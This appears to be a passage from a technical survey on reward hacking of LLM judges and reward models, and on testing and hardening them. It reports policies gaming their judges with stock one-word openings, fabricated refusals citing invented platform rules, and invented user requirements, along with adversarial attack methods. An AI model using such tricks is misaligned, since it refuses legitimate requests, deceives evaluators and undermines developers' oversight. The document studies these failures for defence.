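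A policy has no norm bound, so the extra length would not hinder it. It only needs a response that the judge accepts on many prompts, and such responses exist. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) lists universal attack phrases of one to four words, learned against language model judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests ten strings with no content, such as punctuation marks and stock openings, as answers to problems from five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, accepted a one-word opening on 69% to 91% of problems, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o accepted the same word on 10% to 41%. Both models were about 94% accurate on a standard test of such judges.

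The judge's prompt may explain why these strings work so widely. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and gave Qwen2.5-72B only the reference answer and the response, its average false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that sees a question next to its correct answer may tend to approve the pair and mostly ignore the response, whatever the details of the problem. But on a set of more open questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

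### How shared weights suppress some exploits and amplify others

*Wrong the Same Way* directly tests the effect of shared weights. Its policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a two-digit string. Because there are only 100 possible answers, the researchers could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems have the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the false-positive rate. As a control, they trained a policy with separate parameters for each problem.

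The hack fraction is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, averaged over problems. It was about 0.13 before training, and the table shows how much it had changed by the end of training.

| Training method | Shared weights, each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Shared weights, same wrong answer accepted on all | Separate parameters, one problem | Separate parameters, all problems |
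|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, a common optimizer | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| GRPO with sampled responses | −0.10 | +0.66 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.08 | +0.87 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Under plain gradient descent, the shared policy finished with a hack fraction of 0.051 and an accuracy of 92.6% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When one wrong answer worked on all of them, the hack fraction was 1.000 and accuracy was zero. These figures come from separate runs with different verifiers.

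With separate parameters, the number of problems that shared the error made no difference. The levels in those columns differ from the shared policy's partly because a table of free parameters trains differently from a transformer. The researchers therefore ran a cleaner control under Adam, giving each problem its own copy of the same transformer. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, the copies ended with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the shared policy.

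The mechanism is the baseline that the training algorithm subtracts from each reward. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $V$ of the policy's responses on every problem. On a problem where it accepts the wrong answer $h$, that answer has an advantage of $1-V$. On a problem where it rejects $h$, the advantage is $-V$. With shared weights, each update also affects the probability of $h$ on other problems. Write $w_{x'}$ for the influence of problem $x'$, which is the probability of $h$ on that problem multiplied by how strongly an update there carries over. The total push on $h$ is then proportional to

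$$\sum_{x'} w_{x'}\big(r(x',h) - V\big) = W\,(u_{\text{eff}} - V),$$

where $W$ is the sum of the influences and $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the share of that sum on problems whose verifier accepts $h$. The push changes sign when $u_{\text{eff}}$ equals the acceptance rate. If all the influences are equal, $u_{\text{eff}}$ is simply the share of problems on which the wrong answer works:

| Problems that accept the wrong answer | Push when $V = 0.475$, as at the start | Push when $V = 0.90$ |
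|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | −0.46 | −0.88 |
| 48 of 64 | +0.28 | −0.15 |
| 64 of 64 | +0.53 | +0.10 |

In the middle row, training can first amplify an exploit and later suppress it as the policy improves. The same threshold appeared in the formula for a pattern's average advantage under GRPO. That average is taken over prompts, and it determines what the policy learns only because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt.

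A universal wrong answer also has an advantage over right answers, because each problem on which the judge accepts it helps to reinforce it on all the others, whereas most problems have different right answers. In the experiment, the updates that favoured a universal wrong answer on different problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for those that favoured right answers.

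The equation captures only part of what happens during training. Its more general form, with measured influences, predicted the direction of the cross-problem effect on 70% of individual problems, and the effects it leaves out were about as large as those it includes. The results also depend on training settings. Under Adam, the ten runs with a universal wrong answer ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56, so the average rise of 0.03 is not clearly different from zero. At the next higher learning rate, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average. The suppression of narrow exploits failed at the two highest learning rates, where the shared policy amplified even wrong answers that worked on a single problem.

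The same verifier flaw can affect policies differently, because $u_{\text{eff}}$ depends on which problems the policy gives the wrong answer to. In the main runs, the researchers had taught the starting policy to give each wrong answer mostly on the problems where the verifier accepts it. When the verifier accepted a wrong answer on 16 of the 64 problems, those 16 accounted for 68% of the policy's total probability of giving it. In another set of runs, the starting policy gave one wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Training with shared weights then suppressed that answer even when the verifier accepted it on half the problems.

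This weakens the judge's protection against more capable policies. A policy that can recognize the prompts where a trick works can use it there and avoid most of the penalty elsewhere. The paper notes that nobody has estimated $u_{\text{eff}}$ for the language model experiments it discusses. Its toy setting also treats a shared error as one identical string, while a language model can apply the same strategy in different words on every prompt.

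### What patches and a KL penalty change

Verifier errors that many prompts share should be fixed first. *Wrong the Same Way* made a verifier accept one wrong answer on all 64 problems, plus one further wrong answer per problem, then compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the repair removed the shared answer and 90.9% when it removed the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 points. The verifier accepted at least 97% of responses in every case, so the reward curve would not have revealed the difference.

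A KL penalty can remove the benefit of sharing. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 stopped the hack fraction from falling, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under the formula for the tilted policy, right answers and accepted wrong ones receive the same reward, so the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. About 13% of accepted answers therefore remained wrong, which limits accuracy to about 87% even if the policy never gives a rejected answer. The penalty helps only when the reference policy has a better mix of right and wrong answers than training would otherwise reach, as may happen with a universal exploit.

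### What enforces capability when the judge is the only reward

The training objective has no term for capability. If the judge provides the only reward, the policy has an incentive to keep solving problems only where doing so earns more reward than the exploit does.

Zhao and colleagues discovered their strings when a training run with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge failed this condition. The policy stopped solving the problems and wrote only stock openings, which the judge kept rewarding. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence surged.

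Suppose a policy reliably solves 60% of its problems and the judge accepts a stock opening on 90% of all the problems. Switching entirely to the opening raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.90. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, that gain would offset the penalty for a divergence of up to 300 nats. Solving the problems would give a higher average reward than the opening only if the policy solved more than 90% of them.

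A policy that solved the 60% and used the opening on the rest would get a score of $0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.96$ from the judge, higher than the collapsed policy's. An ideal optimizer would therefore have kept its ability to solve problems. Shared weights may explain why a real run loses that ability, since nearly every problem reinforces the opening, while few other problems reinforce any given solution. Nobody has tested this explanation on Zhao and colleagues' run, but it fits the toy experiment, where separate copies of the policy stayed accurate and the shared policy did not. If the explanation is right, sharing weights, which was supposed to protect the judge, can also destroy the policy's capability.

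### A useless policy with a high gold score

A developer who watches a gold score should notice such a collapse. But in their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues found a case where the gold score rose instead.

Their gold scores came from gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these ratings. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, wrote out their reasoning first. These judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning (distillation), and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold ones.

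Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three small chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts the judges had not seen. The gold judge rated the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tested KL penalties with only the largest of these judges, and the penalties made no difference to the hacking.

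With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read the responses and found that the high scores came from adversarial text. In one example, the user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, declined and claimed that the platform's rules forbade the request. It then added text that made the response appear to have ended, a favourable assessment of the refusal, and a list of invented rules that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge treated the invented rules as real and gave the response a 9. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

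The judge's prompt already contained a rule against text written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

The result also shows how a policy can learn an attack that works across prompts. It learned one strategy for all of them, inventing rules that always matched the user's request. Because the text changes every time, a filter that looks for a fixed string would not catch the attack.

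The exploit also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses from two models, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% on the same prompts. On difficult technical prompts, the Llama policy scored only 39.1%, against a stronger baseline, o3-mini. The policies trained from the other two models scored lower on the benchmark.

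Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its outputs added invented requirements to the user's request, claimed to meet them and praised the result. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the other model down for ignoring them.

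The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses was a poor predictor of which policies would reach a high gold score. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
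| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Similar hacking |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the distilled one led to a high gold score. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. A less favourable possibility is that the distilled judges learned the gold judge's mistakes by imitating its thinking, so a policy that fooled one could also fool the other. The judges without distillation had different flaws, and the gold judge could detect when a policy exploited them. The success against GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, suggests that at least some of the flaws shared by the distilled and gold judges are common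 to many language models.

The study is sometimes hard to classify because its gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is also what fails. The refusing policy hacked its reward under any definition of reward hacking based on what the user asked for, but not under one that uses that judge's score as the gold score.

### Safeguards that make capability a constraint

**A second reward** changes what the policy gains from an exploit. Suppose developers add a capability reward $c$ with weight $\lambda$, so that the policy maximizes $r + \lambda c$. An exploit that raises the judge's score by $\Delta r$ and lowers the capability reward by $\Delta c$ stops paying when

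$$\lambda\,\Delta c > \Delta r.$$

If an honest essay scores 7 and the fabricated refusal scores 9, a check that gives 1 point for attempting the task and 0 for declining needs a weight above 2 for the essay to score higher. The developers would have to apply this check only to requests they know are harmless, to avoid discouraging proper refusals.

None of the experiments described above tested such a reward, and it could be ineffective for two reasons. The checks may make the same mistakes. If two checks each accept a kind of bad response 5% of the time, both accept it 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if their errors are identical. The second check may also cover the wrong prompts. Mixing in mathematics problems with rule-checked answers trains the policy to keep solving mathematics, but not to keep writing essays, because it can tell the two kinds of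 request apart.

**Held-out gold checks** don't change the policy's incentive, so they constrain it only if developers act on the results. They also need a gold score whose errors differ from the training judge's. For the fabricated refusals, simple measurements such as the share of harmless requests the policy attempts would have been more informative than gpt-oss-120b. In Zhao and colleagues' run, response length alone would have been enough. Reading a small random sample of responses works well once an exploit is common. If 10% of responses contain the exploit, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

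**Early stopping** works only if the gold score falls when the policy gets worse. With the non-reasoning judges, a developer could keep the checkpoint with the highest gold score and avoid most of the later damage. With the distilled reasoning judges, the same rule would select a late checkpoint from after the policy had learned to refuse. The gold score's sudden acceleration after several hundred steps was a warning sign, but a developer would have had to treat rapid improvement as a reason to inspect the responses.

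### Exploits that leave capability intact

Even a well-enforced capability requirement doesn't rule out exploits that a policy can combine with useful answers. For example, the policy can solve a problem correctly and then pad or praise the solution. The invented requirements in the pairwise experiment could accompany a good answer as easily as a bad one. For these exploits $\Delta c$ is close to zero, so no weight on the capability reward removes the incentive to use them. Developers have to penalize the feature itself or correct the judge's preference for it.

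Requiring the policy to stay as capable as it was at the start also fails to detect a policy that improves less than it should. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the polite opening word caused accuracy to stop rising well short of the level reached with a correct verifier. A developer who checked only for a decline would probably have approved that policy. To detect the shortfall, the developer would have to compare the run with one that used a better judge, or at least estimate how much the policy should have improved.

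Bluffing on problems the policy can't solve is the exploit most compatible with staying capable. An honest failure and a convincing wrong answer both count as wrong, so replacing one with the other leaves accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example, the policy that solves 60% of its problems and exploits the judge on the rest has the same accuracy as an honest policy, but the judge accepts 96% of its responses. Requiring a minimum accuracy of 60% would not detect this. Comparing the judge's verdicts with gold verdicts on the same responses would reveal a gap of 36 points, all of it on the problems the policy fails. Regrading should therefore include plenty of those problems, although reliable gold scores are often hardest to obtain for them.

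## Testing and hardening a judge with small edits

Robustness researchers usually test a judge by making small edits to saved responses and checking whether its scores change. They can then harden the judge by training it on edited responses too. Both steps take little compute, and neither requires a policy. But Liu and colleagues' survey for statisticians points out that a judge can predict well on one distribution of responses and still fail on the one an optimized policy produces. An edited test set is a third distribution, which may not resemble the policy's.

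### Text versions of the norm ball

A language model first converts each token of a text into a vector called an embedding. Unlike words, these vectors can change by any amount, however small, so a norm ball is a meaningful limit on the changes. The attacker shifts the embeddings within a radius $\epsilon$, in the direction that does the most damage. The shifted vectors almost never match real tokens, so no policy could write the resulting input.

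Tamber and colleagues used such a ball to train judges, which they then attacked with four kinds of change to actual text:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens. If token $a$ has embedding $v_a$, replacing it with token $b$ changes the score by roughly $(v_b - v_a)\cdot\nabla_{v_a} r$. The attacker uses this estimate to shortlist replacements, then has the judge score them.
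- Model-proposed swaps use a second language model, which suggests words that fit the context. The results are much more readable.
- Inserted sentences come from web pages and Wikipedia and have nothing to do with the response.

The first three attacks use a search that keeps the 16 best versions of a rejected response, tries 16 changes to each, and repeats this up to 512 times. So the judge may score 131,072 versions of a single response. In the same study's reinforcement learning runs, the policy wrote four responses per prompt.

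The test used 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts. Tamber and colleagues kept only prompts on which every judge under test already ranked the chosen response first, so that each successful attack would be due to the edits. This filter is sensible for comparing attacks, but it removes the ordinary ranking errors that a policy exploits first. The judge without hardening was only 65% accurate on the full benchmark, so those errors were common.

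### Training a judge on edits

Let $E$ be the embeddings of a prompt and its two responses, and let $L$ be the usual preference loss, $-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Embedding-ball training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,E)+\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta,E+\delta)\Big].$$

Tamber and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by taking a single gradient step from a random starting point. This is a much weaker search than that of Mądry and colleagues, who took many steps.

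For the simple edits, the gradient-guided swaps and the inserted sentences, they made one change to each response $y$ to get $\tilde y$ and added the penalty

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

An edit that raises the score by 0.5 incurs a penalty of $0.25w$, and an edit that lowers it incurs none. The penalty requires no new labels because it is based on the assumption that a random edit never improves a response. A fifth method penalized any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The combined method used everything except paraphrases.

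Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter judges with each method. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at medium training strength.

| Training method | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Model-proposed swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
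| Embedding ball | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Combined training also made successful attacks slower. With failed attacks counted as 512 rounds, the average rose from 98 to 276 rounds for simple edits and from 94 to 272 for gradient-guided swaps, but only from 49 to 83 for model-proposed swaps.

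Part of the combination's lead comes from the choice of medium strength. At the highest strength, training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rates of the three search attacks to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%.

### Which protection transfers

Tamber and colleagues measured transfer by training judges at several strengths and checking whether stronger training went with more resistance to each attack. The table gives the rank correlations for the reward models, where 1 would mean that resistance always rises with training strength. The original correlations for inserted sentences use the attack's success rate, so the table reverses their signs to make positive values mean more resistance in every row.

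| Attack | Trained on simple edits | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Embedding ball | Trained on inserted sentences | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Model-proposed swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

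Training a judge on one kind of local edit protects it well against the other. Embedding-ball training is the method most similar to the classic defence, but it transfers less well than training on inserted sentences to every attack on text.

A correlation can also be high even when the attack nearly always works. Training on gradient-guided swaps has a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to model-proposed swaps, yet at medium strength the attack succeeds 97.0% of the time. The correlation mostly reflects the extra rounds the attacker needs.

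Model-proposed swaps matter most here because they produce the text closest to what a policy might write. Hardening also reduced this attack least. But some of its successes may not be errors by the judge. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, a rejected response complies with a harmful request. After 195 swaps, its ending has become a clumsy warning that such content is dangerous and not allowed. The response is still bad because its first five steps are unchanged, but a higher score for the ending is not obviously wrong. Tamber and colleagues similarly say that many single swaps may be valid changes of wording. Nobody regraded the edited responses, so we don't know how many of the successes are real errors.

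### Why the ball missed inserted text

Embedding-ball training had an erratic effect on attacks that insert sentences. These attacks succeeded 2.33% of the time against the judge without hardening, compared with 3.97% after training at the smallest of three radii, 1.99% at the middle one, and 4.01% at the largest. The cause may be geometric, but Tamber and colleagues don't test it.

Within a very small ball, the loss is nearly linear, so its maximum is about

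$$L(\theta,E)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_E L\|_2.$$

The training therefore penalizes steep gradients and makes the judge's scores flatter around each training example. Gradient-guided swaps exploit the same gradients, which explains why some protection carries over to them. But swapping a token moves its embedding much further than the radius, which was $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, in the middle setting. If embeddings have 3,072 entries of typical size 0.01, two unrelated tokens are about 0.8 apart, more than 6,000 times that radius.

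The ball contains only shifted versions of the existing vectors, so it doesn't include an inserted sentence at any radius. An insertion adds new vectors, moves the later tokens to new positions and gives the judge more text to combine with the rest. Flat scores around the original sequence are therefore little evidence of how the judge would score a longer one.

This explanation is incomplete. Tamber and colleagues also hardened retrieval models, which find passages relevant to a query. In those models, stronger embedding-ball training did correlate with more resistance to inserted sentences (0.58, with the sign again reversed). A developer should therefore test inserted text directly rather than assume that the ball does or doesn't cover it.

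### Policies trained against the hardened judges

Tamber and colleagues then used their judges as rewards, which few studies of hardening do. They trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against judges of the same size, on the same prompts used to train the judges. They compared the original judge with two judges hardened by the combined method, one at medium and one at high strength, using KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02.

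Policies trained against the hardened judges tended to drift less per token, and least with the high-strength judge. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of responses to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

| Comparison | KL coefficient | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-strength judge vs original judge | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
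| High-strength judge vs original judge | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium-strength judge vs original judge | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium-strength judge vs original judge | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Original judge vs no reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the ones due to hardening are small. Excluding ties, the policies from the high-strength judge won 52% of comparisons at the lower KL coefficient and 54% at the higher one. Their average advantages were 0.07 and 0.10 on the evaluator's scale from −2 to 2. The significance test accounts for variation between prompts but not for variation between repeated training runs, which could easily be as large as the effect.

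Lower drift is consistent with less reward hacking, as Tamber and colleagues say, but it is weak evidence for it. Drift could also fall because the judge gave the policy less to learn, though the evaluator's preferences count against that explanation. The study plots the judge's score and the KL divergence during training but no gold score, so a reader cannot see whether quality ever stalled or fell. Even the policy trained against the original judge ended up better than the untrained model, so any hacking had not yet cancelled the gains from training. The study doesn't show what would happen in a longer run where hacking did cancel them.

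The evaluator is also a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the judge, as GPT-4.1 apparently did in the experiments with reasoning judges. Using Gemini to evaluate policies trained against Llama-based judges reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

It is hard to tell whether norm-ball training helps, mainly because the combined method has four parts and no policy was trained against a judge hardened with the embedding ball alone. Any of the other parts could account for the result. The penalty on inserted sentences is a good candidate because it discourages the judge from rewarding irrelevant text, which a policy can easily write. The attack rates also come from the 3-billion-parameter judges, while the preference results come from the 8-billion-parameter ones, for which the hardening settings were simply reused.

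Better ranking of ordinary responses probably does not explain the high-strength judge's advantage, because that judge was almost exactly as accurate as the original. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that hardening a judge with a mixture of edits can make it a better reward.

### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests judges with 28 fixed transformations instead of searching for damaging edits. It applies them to the examples of RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The transformations include paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Most apply equally to both responses, so any loss of style affects both and the better one should still rank first.

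Ten of the top publicly available judges all lost accuracy when tested, sometimes falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger judges were not much more robust. Among seven judges of the same type, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Some of these failures matter for training. In RewardBench's mathematics examples, every correct response puts its final answer in a box, while every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one judge's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A policy can easily learn to use a box, so a judge that gives credit for the box is a poor reward. Several other transformations change only the prompt, for example by encoding it in a simple cipher. Failures on these matter much less, because a policy in ordinary training does not choose its prompts.

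To harden a judge, Wu and colleagues trained it on human scores $s$ with an extra term for a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big], \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

They compared this with a simpler method that treats the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same scores. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy each judge lost under the transformations.

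| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

The penalty mostly helped with transformations the judge was not trained on. On Chat Hard, it barely changed the loss under paraphrasing (6.6 points before and 6.4 after) but nearly halved the average loss under the other transformations, from 17.1 to 8.9. This suggests the penalty makes the judge less sensitive to wording in general, instead of training it to recognize paraphrases.

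Tamber and colleagues found little benefit from paraphrase training, which seems to conflict with this result, but both findings can hold because the tests differ. A fixed transformation is applied whatever its effect on the score, while a search tries up to 131,072 versions and keeps the most damaging one. Wu and colleagues also gave the penalty a weight of 10, compared with about 0.001 for the medium-strength judge of Tamber and colleagues, although the weights are not directly comparable because the scores have different scales.

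Wu and colleagues also used their hardened judge to pick the best of 64 sampled responses, and in a second test they fine-tuned a model on such picks. Responses chosen with the hardened judge won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with a standard judge. Among pairs of responses of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings with 100 to 250 pairs each, so the 52% is within sampling error of an even split.

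This is encouraging, but the optimization was light. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats and cannot make any response more than 64 times as likely. The evaluator, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, also wrote the paraphrases used to train the hardened judge, so the judge may have learned some of the evaluator's preferences.

Later work uses *reWordBench* to compare training recipes. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes it among its tests of three recipes on several base models. A recipe's score on the benchmark is useful to a developer choosing a reward only if it predicts what happens in training.

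### Whether perturbation scores predict training outcomes

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far. It measures the judge's confidence in the better response, $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, before and after each of ten kinds of perturbation. It defines risk as the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. Among 26 judges, rewording and translating the responses caused the most widespread problems.

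From these judges they chose five with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies, one under ordinary conditions and one on perturbed prompts with instructions that led it to write in the perturbed styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses, ignoring differences in style. The higher a judge's risk, the worse the policy trained on perturbed prompts tended to do relative to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

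The strong correlation shows that a perturbation score predicts how well training tolerates noise of the same kind, but not whether a policy will hack the judge. Each policy competes only against another policy trained with the same judge. If both exploit a flaw in the judge until their responses are equally useless, neither beats the other and the judge appears perfectly robust. Choosing five judges from each end of the scale probably also makes the correlation stronger than it would be among ten typical judges.

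In *Reward Under Attack*, perturbation tests wrongly suggested that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was robust. It is the only judge in the study that went through both the edit tests and reinforcement learning. Rephrasing a mathematical solution changed its score by an average of only −0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, but with 100 tokens, the average score on eight new problems fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

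When the researchers used the judge as the reward in GRPO, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 steps and its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge gives a solution the score of its worst step. The researchers think this protected it from the token search on existing text, because raising one step's score lowered another's. But this scoring rule also lets a policy avoid having a bad step by writing a single empty one.

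One test did give a hint. When the researchers removed the question entirely, the judge's score fell by only 0.07 on average. If an edit should lower the score but doesn't, the judge gives little weight to something important. Tests like this seem more useful for finding exploits than tests of whether harmless edits leave the score unchanged, though this is one case seen in hindsight.

The same study suggests that harmless edits can affect scores differently on a policy's own text than on ordinary solutions. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the average score from another judge, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, by 0.02. Rephrasing the solutions of a policy that had trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version lowered that version's average score from 0.641 to 0.472. Rephrasing would be expected to matter more after training, because training selects wording that the judge overrates,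 but the two versions may also differ in robustness.

Resistance to edits and resistance to optimization may not rise together as judges get larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger judges withstood optimization better. Tamber and colleagues tested three related judges with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and simple edits succeeded 86.0%, 57.3% and 84.0% of the time, respectively. The two studies used different model families, so the comparison is indirect.

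### Using a perturbation score

Perturbation tests work well for comparing versions of a judge. If a new version reverses many more rankings when someone changes the formatting, the developer has found a defect with very little work. The comparison has to use the same responses, edits and search effort. When Tamber and colleagues tested their retrieval models with a search of at most 8,192 versions per text, simple edits succeeded 72% of the time against the original model and 9% against a hardened one. With the larger search, the rates were 99.7% and 78%.

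The scores are also informative when outsiders submit the text, since they can edit it freely and keep whatever works. A policy in training cannot edit its text this way. Simple edits needed an average of 98 rounds against the original judge and 276 against the hardened one. If a model misspells one word in a thousand, independently, the chance that a 400-word response contains exactly 98 misspelled words is about one in $10^{199}$, and the chance that it contains exactly 276 is about one in $10^{722}$. Hardening made the attack nearly three times as long, but the policy would never have found it against either judge.

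An attack rate therefore doesn't measure exposure, because it is calculated over the responses that somebody chose to attack, not over what the policy writes. A developer can make the test more relevant to training by starting from the policy's own samples and applying changes that the policy already makes, such as its usual headings, closing sentences and amount of padding.

The developer should then record the size of each score change as well as any reversed rankings. Suppose the policy adds a certain closing sentence to 10% of its responses, and the sentence raises the score by 0.2 standard deviations without improving the response. This increase would rarely reverse a ranking between a good response and a bad one, but responses with the sentence would have an average advantage of about 0.18, so training would steadily make the sentence more common.

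A judge can score well on perturbation tests and still be unsuitable as a reward. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites earlier findings that judges trained on the same data can behave very differently once their inputs shift, so two judges with equal scores on edited text may differ on text a policy produces. The Qwen judge would have passed a test based on rephrasing and token search, but a short pilot run of policy optimization would have exposed its flaw within 100 steps.

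## Testing and hardening a judge with responses a policy can produce

A policy writes whole responses, so making small edits to saved responses is a poor simulation of how it would attack a judge. Developers can simulate this better by training a policy to attack the judge, by searching only among strings that a language model is likely to write, or by running the planned reinforcement learning on a small scale. These tests take more compute than edits and can give conflicting results about which judges are safe.

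### Training a policy to attack the judge

The attack that Bukharin and colleagues developed, called Adv-RM, sets two judges against each other. The first, $r_1$, is the target. The second, $r_2$, is a rough substitute for the gold score. Both are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy that starts as an ordinary chat model then learns by reinforcement learning to maximize

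$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

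Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and the threshold is 0. A good response that scores 3 with the target and 2 with the second judge earns −17, while a bad one that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second judge earns 20.5. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the second judge scores very low and the target slightly overrates.

The attack needs both the unequal weights and the threshold. In an ablation by Bukharin and colleagues, the success rate fell from 93% to 73% with the removal of a final filter on the attacks, to 16% with the removal of the unequal weights, and to zero with the removal of the threshold. With equal weights, the policy can earn a high reward by writing something that both judges score highly and the target scores higher. Without the threshold, it can write text that both judges score low.

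In a test on 128 prompts, Adv-RM had a 100% success rate under the strict rule. An over-optimized policy (one trained well past its best point) succeeded 1.3% of the time, and neither synonym swaps nor rewriting responses in styles such as Biblical prose ever succeeded. Adv-RM had four attempts per prompt, while the synonym attack had at least 50. The target had 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores.

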